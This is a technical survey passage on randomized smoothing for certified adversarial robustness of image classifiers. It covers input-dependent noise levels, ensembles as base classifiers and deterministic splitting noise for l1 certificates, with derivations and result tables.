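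Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, independently derived the same ℓ2 certificate and found a way to estimate G with far fewer samples. They subtract ½ from each vote, weight each noise vector by the result, average the weighted vectors in two separate batches, and take the dot product of the two averages. This compares every vector in one batch with every vector in the other, and the number of samples needed grows only with the square root of the dimension. They used 200,000 samples for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million for an ImageNet image. They estimated that computing the whole gradient vector would take 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet.

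With 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10, the uncertainty in G falls to roughly 0.04/σ. That is precise enough to be useful at p = 0.6, where the slope can be as large as 0.39/σ, but not at p = 0.99, where it cannot exceed 0.027/σ. Even with more efficient sampling, Mohapatra and colleagues report only a marginal improvement in ℓ2 certified accuracy, which supports the view that the gradient adds little to an ℓ2 certificate.

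The gradient adds more for other kinds of perturbation. It changes the certified region from a ball to a shape that extends farthest in the direction that raises the score and least in the opposite direction, and this shortest distance sets the ℓ2 radius. For a half-space classifier, the value alone certifies a ball that touches the decision boundary. Adding the gradient certifies everything on the correct side, but the ℓ2 radius stays the same. An attacker who may change only the red channel, or whose perturbation is bounded in ℓ1 norm, usually cannot move the input directly against the gradient, and Mohapatra and colleagues found significant gains for these attacks. Their ℓ1 results were still below those of classifiers smoothed with uniform noise.

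They also proved that the value and all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed score at one point determine the score everywhere. Knowing these exactly would therefore give the exact region in which the top class's score stays above ½, so local information does not inherently limit what can be certified. But the theorem gives no practical way to obtain all the derivatives, and the paper's experiments use none beyond the first.

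### Letting the noise level depend on the input

An image far from any decision boundary can tolerate a lot of noise, so a larger σ would certify a larger radius for it. An image near a boundary needs a small σ to be classified correctly. However, choosing σ separately for each image and applying the usual formula does not give a valid certificate.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the base classifier returns A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 0.25, nearly every noisy copy lands between −1 and 1, so the score for A is 0.99994 and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.96. Now suppose the rule for choosing σ assigns σ = 2 to the input 0.1. Only 38% of its noisy copies land between −1 and 1, so the smoothed classifier returns B, even though 0.1 is well inside the radius supposedly certified at 0.

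The Lipschitz bound compares the smoothed scores of two inputs under the same noise. With σ = 0.25 at both points, the score for A at 0.1 would still be 0.9998. The bound does not limit how much the score can change between two inputs when σ differs between them.

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) chooses σ for each input by gradient ascent on the certified radius, starting from the σ used in training. The search lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another. To make the certificates valid, the method stores every earlier input with its prediction and certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region whose prediction differs from its own, the classifier returns the stored prediction and shrinks the new region to fit inside the stored one. If the new input falls outside the stored regions but its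 own region overlaps one with a different prediction, the classifier shrinks the new region until the two no longer overlap.

For networks trained on noisy images in the standard way, choosing σ per image at certification raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet, with the best model taken at each radius. Choosing σ per image during training as well raised it to 50.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.4% on ImageNet. Networks trained with Salman and colleagues' adversarial method also improved, from 46.7% to 52.1% on CIFAR-10.

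These gains are hard to compare with those of ordinary smoothing, because the certificate describes a classifier whose predictions depend on the inputs it has already processed. An attacker normally submits the perturbed image without first submitting the original. The memory then holds no region around the original, so the prediction for the perturbed image need not match the one the classifier would have given for the original. Alfarra and colleagues never found two test images with different predictions and overlapping regions, so the memory was never needed to resolve a conflict. This is weak reassurance about attacks, because the test set contains no perturbed copies close to its images.

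### How slowly the noise level must vary

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, studied how much σ can change with the certificate still holding without a memory. When σ differs between x and the perturbed input, the worst-case wrong region is a ball or everything outside a ball, instead of a half-space. In one dimension, it is an interval or everything outside an interval, as in the example above.

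The example needed an eightfold change in σ, but on images a change of a few percent is enough. The length of a Gaussian noise vector in N dimensions is close to σ√N and varies little. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the length averages 27.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.35. At σ = 0.47, the average is 26.1, more than four standard deviations lower. A base classifier could therefore return one class for long noise vectors and another for short ones, and its smoothed prediction would change between the two noise levels even if the input stayed the same.

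Súkeník and colleagues proved that if σ₀ is the noise level at x and σ₁ a smaller one at the perturbed input, no certificate is possible when

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2·√(−ln(1 − p)/N)).

The permitted relative change shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. At p = 0.999, a slightly sharper version of the theorem requires σ₁/σ₀ to be at least 0.908 on 28-by-28 handwritten digits, 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. These limits apply at zero distance, and certifying a useful radius requires σ₀ and σ₁ to be even closer.

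A valid method must therefore bound how fast σ changes, and Súkeník and colleagues do this with a Lipschitz constant r for ln σ(x). Within a distance R of x, the noise level stays between σ₀·e^(−rR) and σ₀·e^(rR). Checking these two extremes is enough, and the certified radius is the largest R at which both pass. In their experiments, σ(x) grows with the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, and r is 0.01 or 0.02, so σ can change by at most about 1% or 2% per unit of distance.

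On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits, this beat a constant σ at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by making the drop in certified accuracy at the sampling ceiling less sudden. At 0.5 it was generally worse. Accuracy on clean images did not change significantly, and numerical instability prevented its use on ImageNet.

### Keeping the noise level constant near each input

The limits on σ₁/σ₀ matter only if σ changes inside the certified region. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let σ take a few separate values and certify that it stays constant around each input. If σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x, the classifier in that ball is identical to an ordinary smoothed classifier with that σ. If the ordinary certificate gives a radius R_c, the prediction cannot change within

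min(R_σ, R_c).

Sun and colleagues say their method avoids Súkeník and colleagues' restriction because it uses the Lipschitz proof instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But the two proofs give the same radius for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. The method avoids the restriction because it keeps σ constant in the ball, so the ratio σ₁/σ₀ is exactly 1 there.

Their method uses two smoothed classifiers in sequence. The first chooses σ by classification, with 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 as the classes on CIFAR-10. It has a fixed noise level of 1.0, and Cohen and colleagues' procedure certifies its answer, which gives R_σ. The second classifies the image with the chosen σ and gives R_c. Each certificate may fail with probability 0.0005, so the total risk is at most 0.001. Splitting the risk barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one of their examples.

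To train the first classifier, Sun and colleagues estimate the certified radius of each training image at every candidate σ and favour the values that give larger radii. Training took about 19.5 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, estimating the radii alone took 42 hours on 128 GPUs. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

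The base classifier in these experiments removes noise from the image with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to reverse the addition of noise, and then classifies the result. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The classifier in the last row was trained further at the noise levels that the first stage selects.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
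| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Dual smoothing, same classifier | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Dual smoothing, further training | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

When both use the same classifier, dual smoothing has lower certified accuracy than the best fixed σ at every radius in the table. Further training puts it ahead only at radius 2.0, and the fixed-σ classifiers did not receive that training. Its advantage is that a single classifier keeps some certified accuracy at every radius, whereas σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 drop to zero at the larger ones. It also beats an earlier input-dependent method, Jeong and Shin's multiscale cascade, at most radii, for example by 45.3% to 39.2% at 0.5. The cascade is more accurate on clean images, at 76.5%.

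A perfect choice of σ would at least match the best fixed value for each image, so the shortfall must come from the first stage. Sometimes it picks a poor σ, and sometimes R_σ is smaller than R_c, which reduces the certified radius. Choosing σ is also hard because the first stage sees every image through noise of σ = 1.0, even images that need σ = 0.25. Removing 1.0 from the candidates raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 48.4% without further training of the classifier, but certified accuracy was then zero at radii of 1.75 and above.

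On ImageNet, with 0.5 and 1.0 as the candidate noise levels, dual smoothing with further training reached a certified accuracy of 60.6% at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. The better of the two fixed noise levels reached 64.4%, 52.4% and 24.0%.

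## Ensembles as the base of a smoothed classifier, 2020 to 2022

One way to raise p₁, and with it the certified radius, is to train several networks and use their average, called an ensemble, as the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' certificate applies unchanged to an ensemble.

The gain depends on combining the networks' predictions on each noisy copy before counting votes across copies. Suppose three networks each classify 80% of the noisy copies of an image correctly, and their errors are independent. Averaging their smoothed scores gives 0.80 again, which at σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.42. Taking a majority vote of the networks on each noisy copy instead gives the correct class on 89.6% of copies, which raises the radius to 0.63. Real networks tend to fail on the same noisy copies, so their gain is smaller.

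### How averaging changes the margin

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, modelled how far the networks' errors overlap. They average the raw scores of k networks that differ only in the random seed used for training. For one image and one rival class, a network's margin on a noisy copy has three parts:

margin = m + T + N.

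Here m is the average margin over all training runs, T is the amount by which one run departs from m on the clean image, and N is the change that the noise causes. Averaging k networks leaves m the same and multiplies the variances of T and N by

(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k,

where ζ is the correlation between two networks and can differ for T and N. If ζ = 0, the variance falls to 1/k of its original value. If ζ = 1, it does not fall at all. As k grows, the factor approaches ζ.

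Horváth and colleagues estimated the correlations from 50 copies of ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The correlation was about 0 for T and 0.82 for N. Separately trained networks therefore make unrelated errors on the clean image but respond similarly to the same noise vector. Even an infinitely large ensemble would have 82% of a single network's variance due to noise.

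If T and N are Gaussian and there are two classes, p₁ = Φ(m/s), where s is the standard deviation of T + N. The table applies this formula to an invented image with m = 1, where T and N each have a variance of 0.5 in a single network.

| Networks k | Variance of T | Variance of N | p₁ | Radius from p₁ at σ = 0.25 | Radius of the median run | Runs certified at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 0.250 | 0.354 | 66% |
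| 5 | 0.100 | 0.428 | 0.916 | 0.344 | 0.382 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.419 | 0.928 | 0.365 | 0.386 | 94% |

The p₁ column follows the paper's formula, which averages over both training runs and noise. But a certificate applies to one trained base classifier, for which T is fixed and only N varies between noisy copies. The certified radius is σ·(m + T)/s_N, where s_N is the standard deviation of N. The median run has T = 0, and its radius grows by only 9% between k = 1 and k = 10.

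In this example, averaging mostly makes the outcome of training more predictable. A third of single networks fail to certify the image at a radius of 0.25, compared with 6% of ten-network ensembles. Averaging also makes lucky runs rarer, reducing the share that certify the image at a radius of 0.5 from 28% to 9%.

The paper also gives a lower bound on p₁ that does not assume Gaussian margins. The bound is 1 minus the sum, over the rival classes, of the margin's variance divided by m². It is loose, and for ten networks in the example it guarantees only that p₁ is at least 0.53.

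For one CIFAR-10 image, Horváth and colleagues calculated that using 50 networks instead of one would raise the expected certified radius by 191%, while giving a single network 50 times as many noise samples would raise it by 28%. More samples reduce the variance of the estimate of p₁ but cannot raise p₁ itself. Later work ties this variance to the Lipschitz constant.

### Measured gains

The next table gives results for ResNet-20 at σ = 0.25 on 500 CIFAR-10 test images. The average certified radius is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. Consistency training, a method by Jeong and Shin, penalizes a network when its predictions differ across noisy copies of the same image.

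| Networks k | Average radius, noise training | Certified accuracy at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | Average radius, consistency training | Hours to certify 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.434 | 63.4% | 43.6% | 26.6% | 0.528 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.486 | 66.0% | 49.6% | 34.6% | 0.544 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 65.4% | 50.4% | 36.8% | 0.547 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.510 | 67.4% | 51.8% | 37.4% | 0.547 | 8.3 |
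| 50 | 0.517 | 68.6% | 52.8% | 38.8% | 0.551 | 41.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the first three to five networks, while computation grows in proportion to the number of networks, k. Chance differences between training runs cannot explain the gain. With noise training, the average radius had a standard deviation of 0.005 across 50 single networks and 0.003 across ten ensembles of five. An ensemble of ten networks raised the average radius by 18%, about twice the 9% that the drop in noise variance would give a median run, so the Gaussian model probably misses part of the effect of averaging.

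Results were similar for larger networks. The CIFAR-10 rows below use ResNet-110 at σ = 0.5, and the ImageNet rows use ResNet-50 at σ = 1.0.

| Training | Networks | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
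| CIFAR-10, consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 1 | 1.022 | 43.2% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 29.4% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 3 | 1.108 | 44.6% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 34.0% |

On CIFAR-10, averaging ten networks raised the average radius by 21% with noise training, 7% with consistency training and 3% with Salman and colleagues' adversarial training. The last two methods already make a network's predictions steadier under noise, which leaves less variation for averaging to reduce.

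The average certified radius is an unreliable metric by itself. Sun, Mao and colleagues proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and that the metric responds mostly to improvements on easy images. Here certified accuracy rose too, except with adversarial training at radii 0 and 0.5, where it fell by one image in 500.

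A weak member can make an ensemble less accurate than its best member. Of three adversarially trained ImageNet networks at σ = 1.0, the best classified 40.6% of images correctly at radius 0 and the worst 32.0%. The ensemble that averaged the three classified 38.6% correctly, although its average certified radius was larger than that of any member.

### When an ensemble provably helps

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, had earlier given each network its own weight, chosen to minimize the ensemble's loss on noisy images. They assume that the networks are random draws from a fixed distribution. Under this assumption, they prove that with enough networks, some choice of weights brings the average certified radius within any chosen ε of the best that a broad class of weighted mixtures can achieve. They also prove that training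 can find weights that nearly minimize the loss.

Neither theorem shows that three or ten networks beat one. The number of networks in the guarantee grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the shortfall ε takes 16 times as many. The first theorem also requires a measure of robustness that changes gradually with the radius. This excludes certified accuracy at a fixed radius, because each image's contribution to it jumps from 0 to 1.

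Liu and colleagues motivate the method by noting that averaging and smoothing can be done in either order. This is true of scores, but an average of smoothed scores cannot exceed the highest of them, so the argument cannot explain why an ensemble would have a larger certified radius than all of its members on the same image. Their experiments used Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which counts the ensemble's votes instead of averaging scores. With eight ResNet-110s at σ = 0.5, the ensemble's average certified radius was 0.691, compared with 0.581 for the best member.

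Horváth and colleagues object that this earlier work does not certify individual inputs because it does not account for sampling error. This objection is hard to reconcile with the earlier work's experiments, which ran the standard procedure with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, asked what properties the members need. Let M be the ensemble's margin over a rival class at x, G the length of that margin's gradient, and β a limit on how fast the gradient of any class score can change. Over a distance r, the margin can fall by at most rG + βr². The prediction therefore holds if, for every rival class,

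G ≤ M/r − βr.

They also prove that it cannot hold throughout that distance if G exceeds M/r + βr for some rival. The theorem does not cover cases between the two limits.

An ensemble's gradient is the average of its members' gradients, so it is smaller when they point in different directions. If two equally confident networks have gradients at right angles and β is negligible, the ensemble's guaranteed radius is √2 times that of its members, but if the gradients are parallel, the radius is no larger than theirs.

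The conditions for beating a single network are demanding for smoothed networks, although the abstract describes them as mild. At the paper's limit on β after smoothing, 2/σ², two networks with margins of 0.5 and radii of σ/4 must have gradients more than 106 degrees apart before the theorem guarantees any gain. Since M is at most 1, the sufficient condition also cannot certify a radius above 0.71σ. Yang and colleagues therefore use the theory to design training but certify with the standard procedure.

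The training method adds two penalties for each pair of networks. One is the length of the sum of the two networks' margin gradients, and the other grows as their margins shrink. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the best noise level at each radius.

| Base classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, noise training | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
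| Average of three | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Average of three, with penalties | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| One network, adversarial training | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Average of three | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Average of three, with penalties | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

At large radii, the penalties raise certified accuracy more than plain averaging does. Diversity may not explain all of this gain, because the gradient penalty also falls when each network's own gradient gets shorter. On ImageNet, adding the penalties to adversarially trained ensembles raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 28.2% to 30.4%, but lowered it at radius 0 from 55.2% to 49.8%.

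### What the gain costs

An ensemble of k networks needs k passes for every noisy copy, so a single network could use k times as many samples with the same compute. With noise training, one ResNet-110 with a million samples reached an average certified radius of 0.552, well below the 0.648 of ten networks with 100,000 samples each. With consistency training, the single network reached 0.752, within 0.004 of the ensemble, largely because using a million samples increases the largest radius that can be certified. The single network certified 14.6% of images at radius 2.0, where the ensemble could certify none. At radius 1.5, the ensemble still led by 26.2% to 23.0%.

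Better training often achieves large certified radii with less compute than an ensemble. One consistency-trained ResNet-110 took 3.3 hours to train and had an average certified radius of 0.708, while an ensemble of ten noise-trained ResNet-110s took 17 hours in total and reached 0.648. The ensemble had higher certified accuracy at radii up to 0.5, and the single network had higher accuracy from 0.75 onwards.

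Making a single network deeper helped much less than combining several. ResNet-110 has six times as many parameters as ResNet-20, but with noise training at σ = 0.5 their average radii were 0.535 and 0.534. Three ResNet-20s beat one ResNet-110. Liu and colleagues combined networks of 20, 26 and 32 layers, using a training method that directly rewards a larger certified radius, and matched a ResNet-110 (0.727 against 0.726). The three networks took 33.9 hours to train, compared with 49.4 for the ResNet-110, and needed 35% less computation per noisy copy. These comparisons vary only the depth of one family of networks, so a wider or more modern network might still match an ensemble that uses the same amount of computation.

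Horváth and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for certification with adaptive sampling, which tests whether an image meets a radius chosen in advance. To certify 0.25 at σ = 0.25, p₁ must be at least 0.841. In one version, the procedure first draws 1,000 noisy copies. It certifies the image if at least 880 votes go to the top class and abstains if fewer than 795 do. Otherwise it draws 10,000 fresh copies, with thresholds of 8,538 and 8,270, and if necessary a final 125,000. Each stage gets a third of the permitted risk α, so the total risk stays within α. The procedure does not find the largest radius that could be certified.

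Their other method runs the ensemble's most accurate networks first on each noisy copy and skips the rest if the first K agree. This rule depends only on the noisy copy, so the ensemble is still a valid base classifier. With ten ResNet-110s and K = 5, the method cut certification time by a factor of 1.6 with no loss in average radius.

Together, the two techniques made a ten-network ensemble 67 times faster to certify at a radius of 0.25 and 10 times faster at 0.75. At 0.75, the ensemble took about as long as a single network under the standard procedure. But adaptive sampling also speeds up a single network, by a factor of 35 at 0.25 and 5.4 at 0.75. When each uses the techniques that apply to it, the ensemble still takes about five times as long as the single network.

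Later work has kept the same certificate. *CEAR* (2026) smooths a weighted ensemble and follows Cohen and colleagues' proof, replacing the single network with the ensemble. The number of passes also remains a problem. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) put the usual number at tens of thousands per input, before it is multiplied by k for an ensemble.

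## Exact smoothing without random sampling for ℓ1 perturbations, 2021 to 2022

Ensembles and better training raise the smoothed score, but the certificate still relies on an estimate of that score from random samples. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness*, removed the need for sampling for ℓ1 perturbations of digital images. They designed noise with so few possible settings that a computer can run the base classifier on all of them and average the results exactly. Their design builds on an earlier certificate for uniform noise.

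### The ℓ1 bound for uniform noise

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) added independent uniform noise between −λ and λ to each coordinate. If the base classifier returns the top class with probability p under this noise, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ1 radius of λ(2p − 1). They gave this only as a warm-up example and called the radius inadequate because it cannot exceed λ.

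Levine and Feizi restated the result as a Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier with scores between 0 and 1, uniform noise gives a smoothed score with an ℓ1 Lipschitz constant of

c = 1/(2λ).

To see why, picture the noisy copies of x filling a cube with sides of length 2λ. A perturbation δ shifts the cube, and the old and new cubes overlap in a box with sides 2λ − |δᵢ|. The share of the old cube outside this box is

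1 − (1 − |δ₁|/2λ)·(1 − |δ₂|/2λ)·…,

which is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Inside the box, both inputs produce the same noisy copies equally often. Only the part outside can change the score, and it changes the score by no more than its share of the cube.

For Gaussian noise, a linear bound of this kind loses most of the radius at inputs where the smoothed classifier is confident, and the probit recovers it. The linear bound loses none of the radius when the noise is uniform. For example, suppose the base classifier's output depends only on whether the first noisy coordinate is below some threshold. As that coordinate of the input rises by 2λ, the smoothed score falls linearly from 1 to 0, with the same slope near 1 as near ½.

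Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, derived the ℓ1 radii for many kinds of noise. Gaussian noise has the same radius for ℓ1 as for ℓ2, σ·Φ⁻¹(p), because the most damaging ℓ1 perturbation changes only one coordinate. Uniform noise gives a larger radius than Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation when p is below about 0.93, and a smaller one when p is above it. At p = 0.8 the radius is 1.04σ for uniform noise and 0.84σ for Gaussian noise, and at p = 0.99 the radii are 1.70σ and 2.33σ.

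Yang and colleagues also argued theoretically that noise whose density has cube-shaped contours suits ℓ1 best. In their experiments, uniform noise certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, compared with 16% for Laplace noise. On ImageNet the figures were 42% and 26%.

These certificates still needed 100,000 samples per image. Averaging exactly over independent noise is infeasible, because even two possible noise values per coordinate would give 2³⁰⁷² combinations for a CIFAR-10 image. Using a single random number to set the noise in every coordinate would avoid this, but the Lipschitz bound would then fail. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixels and λ = ½, in which the base classifier returns 1 if the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same noise to both pixels leaves their difference unchanged, so the smoothed score is 1 at (0.8, 0.2)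 and 0 at (0.6, 0.4). These inputs are 0.4 apart in ℓ1, so the bound would allow the score to change by at most 0.4.

### Splitting noise

Levine and Feizi replaced additive noise with random coarsening of the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. For each pixel value xᵢ, their method draws a split position sᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least ½. If sᵢ is below 1, it cuts the range into two parts, and the noisy value is the midpoint of the part that contains xᵢ. If sᵢ is above 1, there is no cut, and the noisy value is ½ regardless of xᵢ. The base classifier's input therefore indicates only which side of the split each pixel value is on.

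Now compare x with x + δ under the same splits. Pixel i gets a different noisy value only if sᵢ falls between xᵢ and xᵢ + δᵢ. That interval has length |δᵢ|, and sᵢ is uniform over a length of 2λ, so the probability is |δᵢ|/(2λ). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

Pr(the two noisy images differ) ≤ |δ₁|/2λ + |δ₂|/2λ + … = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

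The base classifier gives identical noisy images the same score, and its scores for different noisy images differ by at most 1. The smoothed score is therefore 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in ℓ1, with the same constant as for uniform noise.

The union bound holds even when the events are dependent, so the splits of different pixels can be linked in any way, as long as each sᵢ is uniform by itself. They can even all be computed from one random number. Added noise doesn't allow this because its guarantee relies on two different inputs producing the same noisy image, which requires a different noise vector for each input. Linking the coordinates of the noise can remove these overlaps.

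For λ below ½, the method cuts the range at sᵢ, sᵢ + 2λ, sᵢ + 4λ and so on, and the same bound holds. The constant 1/(2λ) is the best possible for every way of linking the splits, but the radius given by the formula can be smaller than the true radius. For example, if every pixel has the same split and λ is large, a split above 1 turns the entire image grey. The answer for the grey image can then have a majority of the votes for every input, so the true radius is infinite but the formula's is finite.

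### The exact average

An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 1 in q = 255 steps of 1/255. Moving a split between two neighbouring levels doesn't change which pixels lie on either side of it, so Levine and Feizi place splits only at the halfway points between levels. This leaves 2λq possible positions. A change of |δᵢ| crosses exactly q|δᵢ| of them, so the probability that a split separates the original and changed values is still |δᵢ|/(2λ).

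Before training, they choose a fixed offset vᵢ for each pixel at random. One number, the base split, then sets every split:

sᵢ = (base split + vᵢ) mod 2λ.

As the base split runs through its 2λq positions, each sᵢ runs through them too. Running the base classifier once per position gives the exact smoothed score of every class. The offsets prevent the whole image from turning grey at once, and they must stay the same in training, prediction and certification. Three random choices of offsets gave best certified accuracies within 0.65 percentage points of one another.

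A case with two pixels and q = 4 is small enough to compute in full. The possible pixel values are 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Setting 2λ = 5/4 gives five split positions, and the offsets are 0 and ½. The base classifier returns A if the first noisy value is larger than the second and B otherwise. The table gives every noisy copy of the input (¾, ¼) and of a neighbour whose first pixel is one step darker.

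| Base split | Splits (s₁, s₂) | Noisy copy of (¾, ¼) | Answer | Noisy copy of (½, ¼) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | (1/8, 5/8) | (0.5625, 0.3125) | A | (0.5625, 0.3125) | A |
| 3/8 | (3/8, 7/8) | (0.6875, 0.4375) | A | (0.6875, 0.4375) | A |
| 5/8 | (5/8, 9/8) | (0.8125, 0.5) | A | (0.3125, 0.5) | B |
| 7/8 | (7/8, 1/8) | (0.4375, 0.5625) | B | (0.4375, 0.5625) | B |
| 9/8 | (9/8, 3/8) | (0.5, 0.1875) | A | (0.5, 0.1875) | A |

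At (¾, ¼), the smoothed scores are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the gap is d = 0.6. The Lipschitz constant is c = 1/(5/4) = 0.8. The gap can shrink by at most 2c per unit of distance, so

radius = d/(2c) = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375.

The perturbed input must also lie on the grid, so the certificate covers a change of one step, or 0.25, in either pixel. The neighbour in the table is one step away. Only the third noisy copy changes, because only the split at 5/8 lies between ½ and ¾. The score for A falls to 0.6 and the prediction stays the same. The prediction changes to B at (½, ½), which is two steps from the original, an ℓ1 distance of 0.5, because three of the five noisy copies there give B.

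Independent splits would have required 25 noisy copies here, and (2λq)³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Results against uniform noise

Levine and Feizi followed the experimental set-up of Yang and colleagues and retrained the uniform-noise networks. They give the noise level as σ = λ/√3, the standard deviation of uniform noise between −λ and λ. On CIFAR-10 they tried 15 noise levels from 0.15 to 3.5, with a 40-layer wide residual network as the base classifier. The table gives certified accuracy over all 10,000 test images, using the best noise level at each radius. Stability training penalizes a network when its output on a noisy image differs from its output on the clean one.

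| Method | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 70.5% | 58.4% | 43.2% | 26.0% | 17.1% |
| Uniform noise, stability training | 71.1% | 60.4% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| Exact splitting noise | 72.3% | 63.1% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 33.6% |
| Exact splitting noise, stability training | 71.2% | 61.0% | 49.4% | 42.7% | 36.5% |

With the better training method for each kind of noise, splitting noise's lead over uniform noise grows from about 1 percentage point at a radius of 0.5 to 9 points at 4.0. Each uniform-noise certificate has at most a 0.001 probability of being wrong, while the splitting-noise certificates have no risk of sampling error.

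Certification is also much faster. The exact average takes about 440 passes through the network at σ = 0.5 and about 3,090 at σ = 3.5, compared with just over 100,000 for uniform noise at any level. At σ = 3.5, a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds to certify, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise.

Levine and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images at noise levels of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. Splitting noise had the higher certified accuracy at each level, with or without stability training. However, *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness whose leaderboard covers papers up to August 2022, lists 49% for splitting noise at a radius of 1.0 and 45% at 2.0. These are lower than Yang and colleagues' best figures for uniform noise with stability training, which are 55% and 48%.

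The coarse choice of noise levels probably explains part of this difference. At σ = 0.5 no radius can exceed λ = 0.87, so the ImageNet result at radius 1.0 had to come from σ = 2.0 or 3.5. On CIFAR-10, σ = 1.25 was best for that radius.

### Where the gain comes from

Unlike uniform noise, exact splitting noise needs no random sampling, and it damages the image less. To separate the two effects, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent splits, which they certified by the usual random sampling.

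At σ = 0.15, all the methods performed about equally. At intermediate noise levels, independent splitting noise did no better than uniform noise, but the exact version beat both, so most of the gain came from removing the sampling. At high noise levels, the largest gap was between uniform noise and independent splitting noise, so using the less damaging noise mattered more than removing the sampling. Removing the sampling helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, particularly at high noise levels.

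Exact averaging helps more by computing the runner-up's score than by removing sampling error. With that score, the method can certify a prediction even when p is below ½. If the three best classes have scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, for example, the sampled procedure abstains, while the exact one certifies a radius of 0.15λ, or 0.91 at σ = 3.5. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, sampling error lowers the confidence bound on p by at most about 0.005, which reduces the radius by about 0.01λ.

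The networks also differ, because each was trained on the noise it would face. The exact method has only 2λq patterns of splits, which may be easier to learn than independent splits. Comparing the results for exact and independent splitting noise therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from easier learning and how much from the better certificate.

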